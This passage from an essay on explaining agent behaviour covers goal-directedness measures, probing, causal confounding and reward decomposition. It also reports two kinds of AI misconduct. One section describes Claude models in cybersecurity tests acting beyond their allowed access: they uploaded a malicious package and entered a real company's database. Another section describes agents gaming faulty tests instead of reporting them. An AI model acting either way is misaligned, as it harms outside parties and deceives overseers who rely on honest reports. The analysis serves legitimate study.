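This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. But Bush and colleagues changed the plan, not the goal. After a successful intervention, the boxes still ended up on their targets, so "to solve the level" explains the network's moves both with and without the intervention. Explaining why it took the longer route requires citing the altered activations. The goal explanation is robust because it leaves out this mechanistic detail.

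*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes more of the mechanism inside a Sokoban network. Particular channels each store future pushes in an assigned direction, and the connections between channels extend a route from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it. Because this account describes how the parts produce the plan, it is much closer than a probe's reading to what Machamer, Darden and Craver had in mind.

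Language models are harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes to a goal square. From its activations they decoded a rough map of each maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. A purely behavioural score counts these moves as evidence against the model having the goal, whereas the decoded map suggests that the model was heading for the goal but was mistaken about the maze.

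This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban results. In a fairly open maze, two of the four moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The true maze also predicted the model's moves better than the single best decoded map did. In early intervention tests, the model's choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the representations they decoded cause the behaviour.

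### Objections to both views

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach measures an objective property of an agent. Their first objection to MEG is about a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches every corner, perhaps because it badly wants cheese, scores the same as one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is always 0 for a goal that the agent cannot affect, so both mice score 0.

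MacDermott and colleagues can reply that MEG measures evidence for a goal, and that an agent can be goal-directed even when that evidence is missing. An observer can put cheese in the grid and look again. The example does refute the crudest behavioural view, that a goal consists in what the agent achieves in its present circumstances. A follower of Dennett should say instead that wanting cheese includes what the mouse would do if there were cheese, just as the driver's goal included what she would do if the road closed.

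Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can always add another detail, and the new goal may predict everything the mouse has done so far equally well. Experimenters can tell some of these goals apart by offering the mouse other food or feeding it first, but no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. Such tests can also reveal unexpected attractions. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some mazes, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually help in games.

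Some differences between goals are only differences in notation. As Abel and Ho explain, rescaling a utility function or adding a constant leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged, so it makes no difference whether cheese is worth 1 or 7. Other goals cannot be written as rewards for single steps. Suppose a car must turn the same way at two junctions in a row, and it reaches the second junction whichever way it turns at the first. If each turn earns its own reward, left-left and right-right together earn as much as left-right and right-left, because each pair of routes contains both turns at both junctions. The two acceptable routes therefore cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho describe a general proof that such cases exist. An observer who considers only step-by-step rewards would miss this goal, even with unlimited data.

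Rajcic and Søgaard object to probing because different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different inner workings. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. But two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, so this result is limited evidence against the probes Bush and colleagues used, which read the activations of one network as it played and did not have to work on any other.

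A further objection is that it can be unclear what a probe's reading means. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. A probe would then find "yellow", and "it is looking for cheese" would be true only because the yellow things around the mouse are cheese. Those who think the goal is inside the agent can accept this, because the state that drives the mouse is still inside it, and someone who knows that the state tracks yellow can predict that the mouse will also run to a lemon. But researchers still have to work out what the state tracks, and they can't rely on the probe's label for this, because they choose the label before they train the probe.

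Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that such scores may be useful but would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations, partly because adding a second mouse makes the calculation far harder. "Only" seems too strong. An observer chooses which goal to test and where to test it, but the mouse's behaviour then determines whether the score is 0.37 or 0.

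### Explaining why Claude attacked real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to explain why four of its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the cases in July. Each model had to get a secret, called the flag, from a target machine. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

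The circumstances partly explain the behaviour. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits. Some tasks had also become impossible. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then tried eight times to abandon the task. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it stop without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

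The models' beliefs are harder to establish. In July Anthropic attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were part of a simulation, because the models often called the internet simulated in their written reasoning. The company now regrets making such strong claims on that basis alone. It showed the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

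Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from selected points in the run with edited evidence. In reruns from just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real internet made it much more likely to say that the target might be real (about 88% of reruns, up from 11%). The share of reruns in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. By List's test, thinking that the target might be real made no difference to what the model did, but being told outright that the host was live did.

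Claude Opus 4.7's actions depended on its belief about permission. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against the site (67% of reruns, compared with 69%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those actions only read data.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond its assigned task. That goal predicts much of what the model did, just as the station predicts the driver's route. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It is again difficult to decide how precisely to specify the goal. "Get the flag" and "get the flag without harming outsiders" predict the same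 behaviour in a properly isolated test, and different behaviour only when a model can reach the real internet. Neither goal fits the results of another experiment, in which Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

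The evidence from inside Mythos 5 is the least certain. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into plain-language descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that it was real. The tool also described some of the model's answers to questions as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive. The tool can produce false descriptions, and a model arguing for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. Bush and colleagues intervened on activations, but Anthropic changed only the text the model read, so its interventions cannot show whether any hidden doubts affected what the model did.

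## How to tell the influence of other agents from the effect of reward

The mouse that scores 0.37 for pursuing cheese is alone in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Neither mouse knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. In one version of the game, both mice benefit when either finds the cheese, while in the other they race for it.

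Suppose mouse B turns right in the race and mouse A turns left. "Because B went right" and "to get the cheese" could both explain A's turn. B's move may have mattered to A only because it left one way to the cheese clear. Or A may avoid other mice, and would have turned left even if there had been no cheese. A's behaviour can also influence B. If B sees A walk away from the cheese, B's best move depends on whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

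Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable once agents influence each other. Calculating a measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness requires knowing what a competent cheese-seeker would do. In a race, that depends on the rival's strategy, which depends on the cheese-seeker's, and the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to measuring how goal-directed the mice are, but less of an obstacle to explaining a particular turn. An observer who controls B can send B left without moving the cheese, or move the cheese and have B repeat its route. If A keeps away from B even in a maze without cheese, then A wasn't avoiding B to get the cheese.

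In traffic, too, the outcome of a manoeuvre can depend on what another driver does. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, tested the planner IGP2 on a merge in front of a car that stops to leave a gap. IGP2 finished in 10.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.8 for a planner that always gives way. The team then changed this scenario and a roundabout scenario so that the other car unexpectedly accelerated. A version of IGP2 that relied on its single best guess about each driver collided in 2–3% of these runs, while the full planner, which allows for other possibilities, had no collisions.

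### How a useful lane change can look harmful

This dependence can make a comparison of rewards misleading. In the invented lane-change example, car 1 slows down in 50 of 100 simulations, and the ego usually changes lanes when car 1 slows down. We can change one number in this example, so that staying behind car 1 when it keeps its speed takes 16 seconds instead of 24.

| | Ego changes lanes | Ego stays |
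|---|---|---|
| Car 1 slows | 45 simulations, 20 s | 5 simulations, 30 s |
| Car 1 keeps its speed | 5 simulations, 18 s | 45 simulations, 16 s |

Changing lanes shortens the journey by 10 seconds when car 1 slows and lengthens it by 2 seconds when it doesn't, so the ego makes the faster choice in 90 of the 100 simulations. But the mean journey time is $(45 \times 20 + 5 \times 18)/50 = 19.8$ seconds with the lane change and $(5 \times 30 + 45 \times 16)/50 = 17.4$ seconds without it. If we explained the lane change by comparing these means, we would tell a passenger that it made the journey 2.4 seconds longer.

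The comparison is misleading because the two groups of simulations contain different traffic. Car 1 slows in 90% of the simulations with a lane change and in 10% of those without one. Slow traffic makes a journey longer whatever the ego does, so the comparison makes lane changes look like the cause of the delay. This is called confounding, which occurs when something that influences the supposed cause also influences the outcome by another route. The same problem arises in medicine when patients on the strongest drug die more often because the sickest patients get it.

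To remove the confounding, one can choose the ego's action from outside, for example by tossing a coin, so that it no longer depends on car 1. Causal notation writes this as $do(\cdot)$. Car 1 then slows in half of each group, and the difference in mean journey time $T$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid do(\text{change})] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(\text{stay})] = \frac{20+18}{2} - \frac{30+16}{2} = 19 - 23 = -4$$

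Changing lanes therefore saves 4 seconds on average. The original comparison overestimated the time with a lane change by 0.8 seconds and underestimated the time without one by 5.6 seconds. These errors add up to the 6.4-second difference between the two results.

The problem gets worse as the ego drives better. If the ego changed lanes every time car 1 slowed and never otherwise, the mean times would be 20 seconds with a lane change and 16 without, so lane changes would seem to add 4 seconds. There would also be no simulations of the ego staying behind a slow car, so nobody could correct the error by comparing changing lanes with staying behind when car 1 slows.

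The mechanistic answer does not change, because each cell still has the same number of simulations and so the correlation between car 1 slowing and the ego changing lanes is still 0.8. The same data can therefore give the right answer about the other driver's influence but the wrong sign for the effect on reward.

The 4-second figure doesn't answer the passenger's question either, because it averages over simulations in which car 1 keeps its speed. On this drive, car 1 slowed down, and the lane change saved 10 seconds. A good explanation needs to set the ego vehicle's action from outside and keep the traffic as it was on that drive.

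### When CEMA is exposed

Unlike the invented example, CEMA does not take both answers from the same simulations. For the teleological answer, it rewinds only to the moment just before the action. Whether the comparison is then sound depends on how IGP2 picks that action in a simulation. As Albrecht and colleagues describe it, IGP2 starts each simulation by drawing a goal and a route for every other vehicle. It then picks the ego's first manoeuvre by a rule that favours options that scored well in earlier simulations or have rarely been tried. This rule does not depend on the new draw, so whether car 1 is about to slow down does not affect whether the ego begins with a lane change. The two groups should therefore contain similar traffic, much as in a randomised trial.

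This prevents confounding only for the first manoeuvre. The ego's later choices depend on where the other cars are, and therefore on the draw. If the simulations for the teleological answer began several seconds earlier, as those for the mechanistic answer do, car 1 could slow down before the ego chose its lane, and the confounding would return. CEMA's driving version avoids this, but the general algorithm allows it. *Causal Social Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the CEMA paper, allows the rollback point to be any fixed distance before the action. Someone who applied the method to warehouse robots with a long rollback could easily get the sign of a reward effect wrong.

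One subtler risk is that the algorithm, which sorts simulations by whether the queried behaviour occurs in them, counts a later lane change as the queried one. If the ego carries on for three seconds and changes lanes only after car 1 brakes, the counted change is again a response to slow traffic. The other risk is that the planner has access to the goals drawn for the other drivers when it picks each manoeuvre. The ego would then change lanes mainly in simulations where car 1 was going to slow down, however late the rollback point is.

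Setting the action by intervention deals with all of these cases. For each draw of the other drivers' goals and routes, we run the simulation twice, once making the ego change lanes and once making it stay, and take the difference in journey time. In the example, 50 pairs would show a saving of 10 seconds and 50 a loss of 2. Pairing also reduces noise, because both runs share the same traffic. We can also keep only the pairs in which car 1 slows, as it really did. Comparing lane changes with stays separately for each kind of traffic is an alternative, but it works only if we have thought of every relevant difference in traffic and have enough simulations of each kind. The table above has only five simulations in each of two cells.

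Intervention can also mislead, because it can make the car do something it would never do on its own. For example, forcing a merge into a closed gap causes a collision, and a large collision penalty in the average would do little to explain why a careful planner merged when the gap was open.

IGP2's simulations also leave out much of the ego's influence on other cars. Those cars adjust their speed to keep a safe distance but follow routes set at the start, so no driver abandons a turn because the ego has blocked it. If the lane change increases the reward only because a van makes room, or fails because the van's driver reacts angrily, CEMA's reward comparison will mostly fail to capture this.

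### When other agents carry the effect

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measure the influence of other agents. Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. In one run, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had instead used vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82.

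The changed treatment could have helped both by altering the patient's condition directly and by leading the clinician and the AI to make different decisions afterwards. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues construct a case in which the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors.

| | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
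|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Hybrid | Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Alternative | Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\tau$ the run that took place and $\tau(Y)$ its actual outcome. Write $Y_a$ for the outcome under the alternative action $a$ and $Y_I$ for the outcome in the hybrid case. The definitions are then:

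- The total counterfactual effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)$, which compares the alternative with what happened.
- The total agent-specific effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)$, which compares the hybrid with what happened. It is the part that passes through agents' later actions.
- The reverse state-specific effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau]$, which compares the hybrid with the alternative. It shows what would be lost or gained if the agents reacted to the new treatment but the patient's body did not.

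The theorem is that the total effect equals the agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - \tau(Y) = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau]\big)$$

The hybrid term cancels, so the proof is one line of algebra. For the patient, the reverse effect is $0.374 - 0.82 = -0.446$. The benefit of $0.82$ is therefore the sum of $0.374$ (about 46%), which would have come through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and $0.446$ (about 54%), which would have come through the patient's condition.

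Changing the treatment and holding all later decisions fixed would be a simpler way to measure the second part, but the two parts would then not always add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this in a grid world where two actors deliver coloured objects on the instructions of a language model. An actor is penalised for crossing a coloured cell, but much less if it is carrying an object of the same colour.

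In an invented version, an actor loses 1 point if its object matches the colour of the cells it crosses and 5 points if the colours clash. The actor carries a pink object across pink cells and loses 1. If it had picked up a green object, the language model would have sent it across green cells and it would still have lost 1, so the total effect is zero. Changing only the route puts a pink object on green cells, and changing only the object puts a green one on pink cells. Each change makes the score worse by 4, so adding the two effects gives −8. The theorem gives $-4 - (-4) = 0$, which matches the total effect.

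The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the split can depend on how the hybrid is built. The algebra would work equally well if the hybrid changed the object first and the route afterwards, but the change of route would then get +4 instead of −4. So 0.374 is one defensible figure for the part that passes through agents, and a different hybrid might give another. The total of 0.82 doesn't depend on this choice.

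Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part among the individual agents. Measuring the clinician's and the AI's effects separately would not give this division, because the sum of the two differed from their joint effect by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions. In the sepsis case, the AI accounts for the larger share and the clinician's own later decisions account for the rest, so the "agent-specific" part includes more than the influence of other agents.

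CEMA's mechanistic explanations trace an action back to the behaviour of other agents that caused it, whereas this method starts from an action and measures how much of its effect each agent transmits. The grid world with the language model shows how much the answers can differ. After the actor picks up the green object, the language model tells it to go to the green delivery point, and any explanation of the actor's new route would cite that instruction. But this method attributes all of the transmitted effect to the actor and none to the language model, because the language model cannot act on the environment itself.

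Both directions can matter for a single lane change. Suppose a van in the next lane brakes to let the ego in. The van brakes after the ego starts to steer, so the braking didn't cause the lane change, but it is part of why the lane change saved time. If the planner predicted that the van would brake, that prediction was also a cause of the lane change. "Because the van let us in" could mean that the braking helped the lane change save time or that the prediction helped cause it, and only the planner's forecast shows whether the lane change relied on the van braking.

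The distinction also affects blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee what a treatment does to a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will react to it. Leaving out the part of the effect that passes through the AI would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

These figures rest on stronger assumptions than CEMA's. The method estimates what would have happened to this patient, so it has to infer the unobserved chance events of the actual run and reuse them. Different causal models can fit the same observations but imply different counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among them by assuming that the chance events are independent of each other and affect outcomes in an orderly way, which they call noise monotonicity. They could run their tests in simulators, but a hospital would have to accept these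 assumptions without verifying them.

### Why AI agents cheat after a teammate cheats

One language model agent's behaviour can also show another what is rewarded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade cheating on the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

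An agent that cheats after seeing another agent's cheat accepted may be imitating that agent. Seeing the cheat accepted also gives the agent reason to expect that its own cheating will be accepted, which is the closest thing to expected reward in these experiments, since the models' weights were fixed. And it shows the agent that a shortcut exists, and the agent might use a shortcut it found in a manual just as readily.

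We can't tell from the figures of 94% and 4% which of these explanations is right, and the figures may be confounded. They come from live teams, where nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if some problems lead to more cheating than others, the problem could have caused both the example and the second cheat. To address this, Vaid intervened in later experiments, as one would with the lane change, by planting the record and changing one feature at a time.

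| What the agents saw | How many cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no example | 30 of 68 | 4 of 68 with no statement |
| A working cheat with no named source | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 with no cheat shown |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or statement about acceptance | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 if an honest teammate also posted a warning |
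| An accepted cheat, presented as a teammate's | 84 of 84 | 72 of 84 if presented as the agent's own earlier attempt |
| An accepted cheat | 96% of 168 | 68% of 168 if an audit had reversed the acceptance |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one | 59 of 172 | |
| One accepted cheater in the record | 96% of 78 | 44% with none, 100% with three |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% of about 160 | 0% with an empty record |

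Imitation explains the cheating less well than one might expect. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, leaving no teammate to imitate, 86% of agents still cheated. Attributing the working cheat in the second row to an accepted teammate made no difference. Nor did a chat message in which the cheater recommended the approach (53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without it). For gpt-5.6-luna, a single cheater had nearly the full effect, whereas agents following the crowd should also respond to a second and third. Two other OpenAI models responded somewhat more to the number of cheaters. The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-terra, for example, rose from 17% with no cheaters to 58% with one and 68% with three. Imitation may still contribute, since 12 more agents out of 84 cheated after a teammate's example than after their own.

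The best evidence that expected reward leads to cheating comes from the agents in the first row of the table. They had no example of cheating to copy, yet 44% cheated once they were told what the system would accept. The comparison is imperfect because these agents worked alone while the others belonged to teams, but agents who worked alone without being told this also rarely cheated. The agents in the last row only saw their honest teammates follow the rules without being rewarded, and that was enough to produce some cheating.

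After an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents still cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, but only 20% did if the record had no label. Both groups had seen the same cheat and the same warning, so neither imitation nor the discovery of a shortcut explains the difference.

However, an agent that sees a cheat accepted may infer either that cheating is rewarded or that the people in charge allow it. Vaid favours the second explanation, partly because agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. In one experiment, the record included a note acknowledging that the test was faulty, but the cheat was still accepted. If agents cared only about getting their code through, the note should have changed little. But the note roughly halved the rate of cheating for two models, gpt-4.1 (86% without it, 44% with it) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% without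 it, 32% with it). Only gpt-5.6-luna changed little (95% without the note, 81% with it). Some agents had probably taken the acceptance as a sign that the code was legitimate.

The discovery of a shortcut explains cheating that acceptance can't explain. About a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected. Cheating also spread through 12 networks of 256 agents where no submission carried a label. Vaid planted one cheater in each, and on the first problem the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. But showing agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating only to 20%, so knowing a shortcut is not usually enough. The code may matter too. When another agent had written the cheat, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 did when the experimenters had written it. None of the three explanations obviously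 predicts this difference.

Agents' behaviour on a new problem also suggests that approval adds to the effect of the example. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In the unlabelled networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. The effect also depended on the agent keeping the earlier conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively.

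An agent's behaviour depends on its own policy as well as on what its teammates did and what the system accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The acceptance of a teammate's cheat therefore explains why gpt-5.6-luna cheated on one occasion and not on another, but it can't explain why one model cheats in a situation where another doesn't.

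Discovery and expected reward remain hard to separate because the agents could run the visible tests themselves, so an agent that tried an unlabelled cheat would immediately learn that it passed. Imitation would be easier to isolate. One could tell agents that a teammate had cheated without showing them the code or saying whether the system accepted it, a condition that Vaid's list does not include. If cheating still rose, the teammate's example would be having an effect of its own.

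## Whether explanations in terms of time are a separate type

The case for treating temporal explanations as a separate type depends on what "temporal" means. Explanations can be sorted by when the events they cite happen. Mechanistic ones cite earlier events, such as a teammate's cheat that an agent copies, and teleological ones cite later events, such as the code approval that an agent cheats to get. Researchers also call an explanation temporal if it shows when an agent expects its rewards, or why a group of agents did their tasks in a particular order.

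### When the cited factor occurs

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which describe the history of the thing explained, from constitutive ones, which describe its parts and organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates both with people's memory for past events. An etiological explanation of how children develop this ability might mention the growth of the hippocampus and the way parents interact with their children. A constitutive explanation of how people store such memories would describe the working parts and what each one does.

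If we add teleological explanations, which cite something later, the lane change has the following timeline.

| What the explanation cites | When it occurs | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Long before | Etiological | Lane changes in such traffic earned above-average reward |
| Other agents' actions | Seconds before | Etiological | The vehicle ahead braked |
| Inner workings | During the choice | Constitutive | The network computed a higher score for the left lane |
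| Future reward | Afterwards | Teleological | The car will arrive sooner |

Where an explanation falls on the timeline is a poor guide to what it is useful for. Training history and the other vehicle's braking both count as etiological, although one explains a lasting tendency and the other a single lane change. Whether the agent's inner workings count as an earlier cause or as part of the behaviour depends on what we want to explain. Computing a score is part of choosing a lane, so it belongs to a constitutive explanation of the choice. But the computation finishes before the wheel turns, so it is an earlier cause in an explanation of the turn. One of CEMA's explanations cites a right turn that another vehicle has yet to make.

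Biologists have had similar trouble. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr separated proximate causes, such as an animal's physiology, from ultimate causes, such as natural selection. His example, which *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells, was a warbler that flew south from his New Hampshire porch on the night of 25 August. The ultimate cause of its departure was that ancestors with the same inherited behaviour had reproduced successfully. In an interview for Web of Stories, Mayr says that such a history produces a genetic programme that starts the migration once the temperature falls below a certain point or the days reach a certain length. He thought a full explanation needed both kinds of cause.

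Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that Mayr used these terms mainly to distinguish immediate from historical causes, while many later biologists used them to distinguish mechanism from function. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, point out that two commentaries defending the term "ultimate causation" disagreed about its meaning. History and function can each exist without the other. A trait that spread through a population by chance has an evolutionary history but no function, and a planning car's lane change on its first drive has a purpose but no history of reward.

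Haig would drop the word "ultimate", and so would Laland and colleagues, who prefer the four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour in 1963. Those questions treat function and history separately. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in a table with two dimensions. One separates proximate from evolutionary explanations, and the other separates questions about a sequence of changes from questions about a single form.

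| | Sequence | Single form |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | How does the trait develop in an individual? | What is its structure, and how does it work? |
| Evolutionary | What is its evolutionary history? | How have variations in it influenced fitness? |

The mechanism of fever includes whatever detects an infection and whatever then raises the body's temperature. A biologist can describe this mechanism without knowing how it develops in a child, which species had it first, or what advantage it gives.

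The scheme fits a trained car fairly well. The network's computations are the mechanism, training is the development, earlier versions of the software are the ancestry, and reward takes the place of fitness. The braking of the vehicle ahead would come under mechanism, as the cue that the car detects. Tinbergen's questions therefore group the traffic with the car's inner workings, not with its training as the timeline does.

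### When the agent expects its rewards

A second kind of temporal explanation stays within future reward and asks when it will arrive. An ordinary Q-value can't show this, because it adds up all future reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, propose Temporal Reward Decomposition, in which the network predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately and adds one number for everything later:

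$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma r_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

These entries sum to the usual Q-value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But the entries can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, since many different lists of rewards have the same total.

In the paper's example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. The discount factor is 0.95.

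| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (treasure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down only because the coins come earlier. The treasure would have to be worth more than about 4.33 points for the drone to fly up. The totals don't show that timing makes the difference, and could suggest that the coins are worth a little more. Splitting the reward by type would not show it either, since it would give 3.52 for coins and 3.26 for treasure.

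The network learns the entries by comparing its forecasts at neighbouring steps. After the drone's first move down, the correct forecast is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. The algorithm multiplies these numbers by 0.95, shifts them one place along, adds the last two together and puts the reward just received, 0, at the front. The result, 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, is the target for the forecast made before the move. Training the network on the total alone did not produce the right entries.

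Predicting hundreds of rewards would need a very large output, so the network can also predict them in groups. With groups of two, the forecast for the coins becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. This covers more time with fewer numbers but shows the timing less precisely.

Towers and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games. They took agents that others had trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, and retrained them to predict separate rewards. In one set of runs with 25 predicted rewards, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals on all three games: 399 against 387 on Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 on Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 on Ms. Pac-Man. Training ran about 10% slower.

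The forecasts match how the games work. In Space Invaders, the agent predicts a reward every eight or nine steps, which makes sense because it can shoot aliens only periodically. It predicts the timing of the next two rewards with confidence, but spreads its predictions of the third and fourth over several steps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the forecast for the next step depends mostly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depends more on the bricks.

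A DQN agent acts on the sum of these predictions, so they help cause its behaviour. But they come from the retrained agent. The original agent may have reached similar totals by predicting rewards at other times, and the method can't show whether it did.

Two methods from 2025 leave the agent unchanged. Ruggeri and colleagues train separate predictors that estimate, for each future step, the probability of an event such as picking up a passenger. Their example is a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and gets stuck in traffic on 10% of moves. With 10 units of fuel, it will probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish the trip around step 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and won't pick up the passenger until at least step 18. The forecasts show this change in strategy, which a single Q-value would not show.

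*TalkToAgent* (2025) gets its timings by running a simulator forward. It also has a language model rewrite the reward function to report each component separately, which splits the Q-value by both component and time. Ruggeri and colleagues allow the same combination and call their split over time "orthogonal" to earlier ways of dividing value.

Both methods predict what will happen if the agent follows its policy, not what the agent itself expects. These can differ because an agent can act on a false forecast. The grid-world agent, for example, kept walking into a wall because it expected gold elsewhere. The methods' predictions can also be wrong, especially for actions the agent would not choose, and an answer to "Why this action rather than that one?" depends on predictions for both actions. In Ruggeri and colleagues' tests, average errors were small, but the largest error in the predicted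 probability of dropping off the passenger was about 0.44 for rejected actions, compared with 0.12 for chosen ones.

### Why tasks happened in a certain order

People watching several agents often want to know why the agents didn't act in the order they expected. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer such questions for teams that share one trained policy. In their example, robots II and III put out a fire, robots I and II remove an obstacle, and robots I and III rescue a victim. A user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first and then split up, with robot I rescuing the victim alone while robots II and III fight the fire.

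1. It builds a simplified model of the policy from sample runs. Each state records which robots have completed which tasks, and the model contains only changes of state that occurred in the samples.
2. It translates the question into a logical formula, $P_{>0}[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond \tau_3))]$. This means that, with some probability above zero, task $\tau_1$ eventually happens, then $\tau_2$, then $\tau_3$.
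3. A program called a model checker searches the model for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the team can do the tasks in the user's order.
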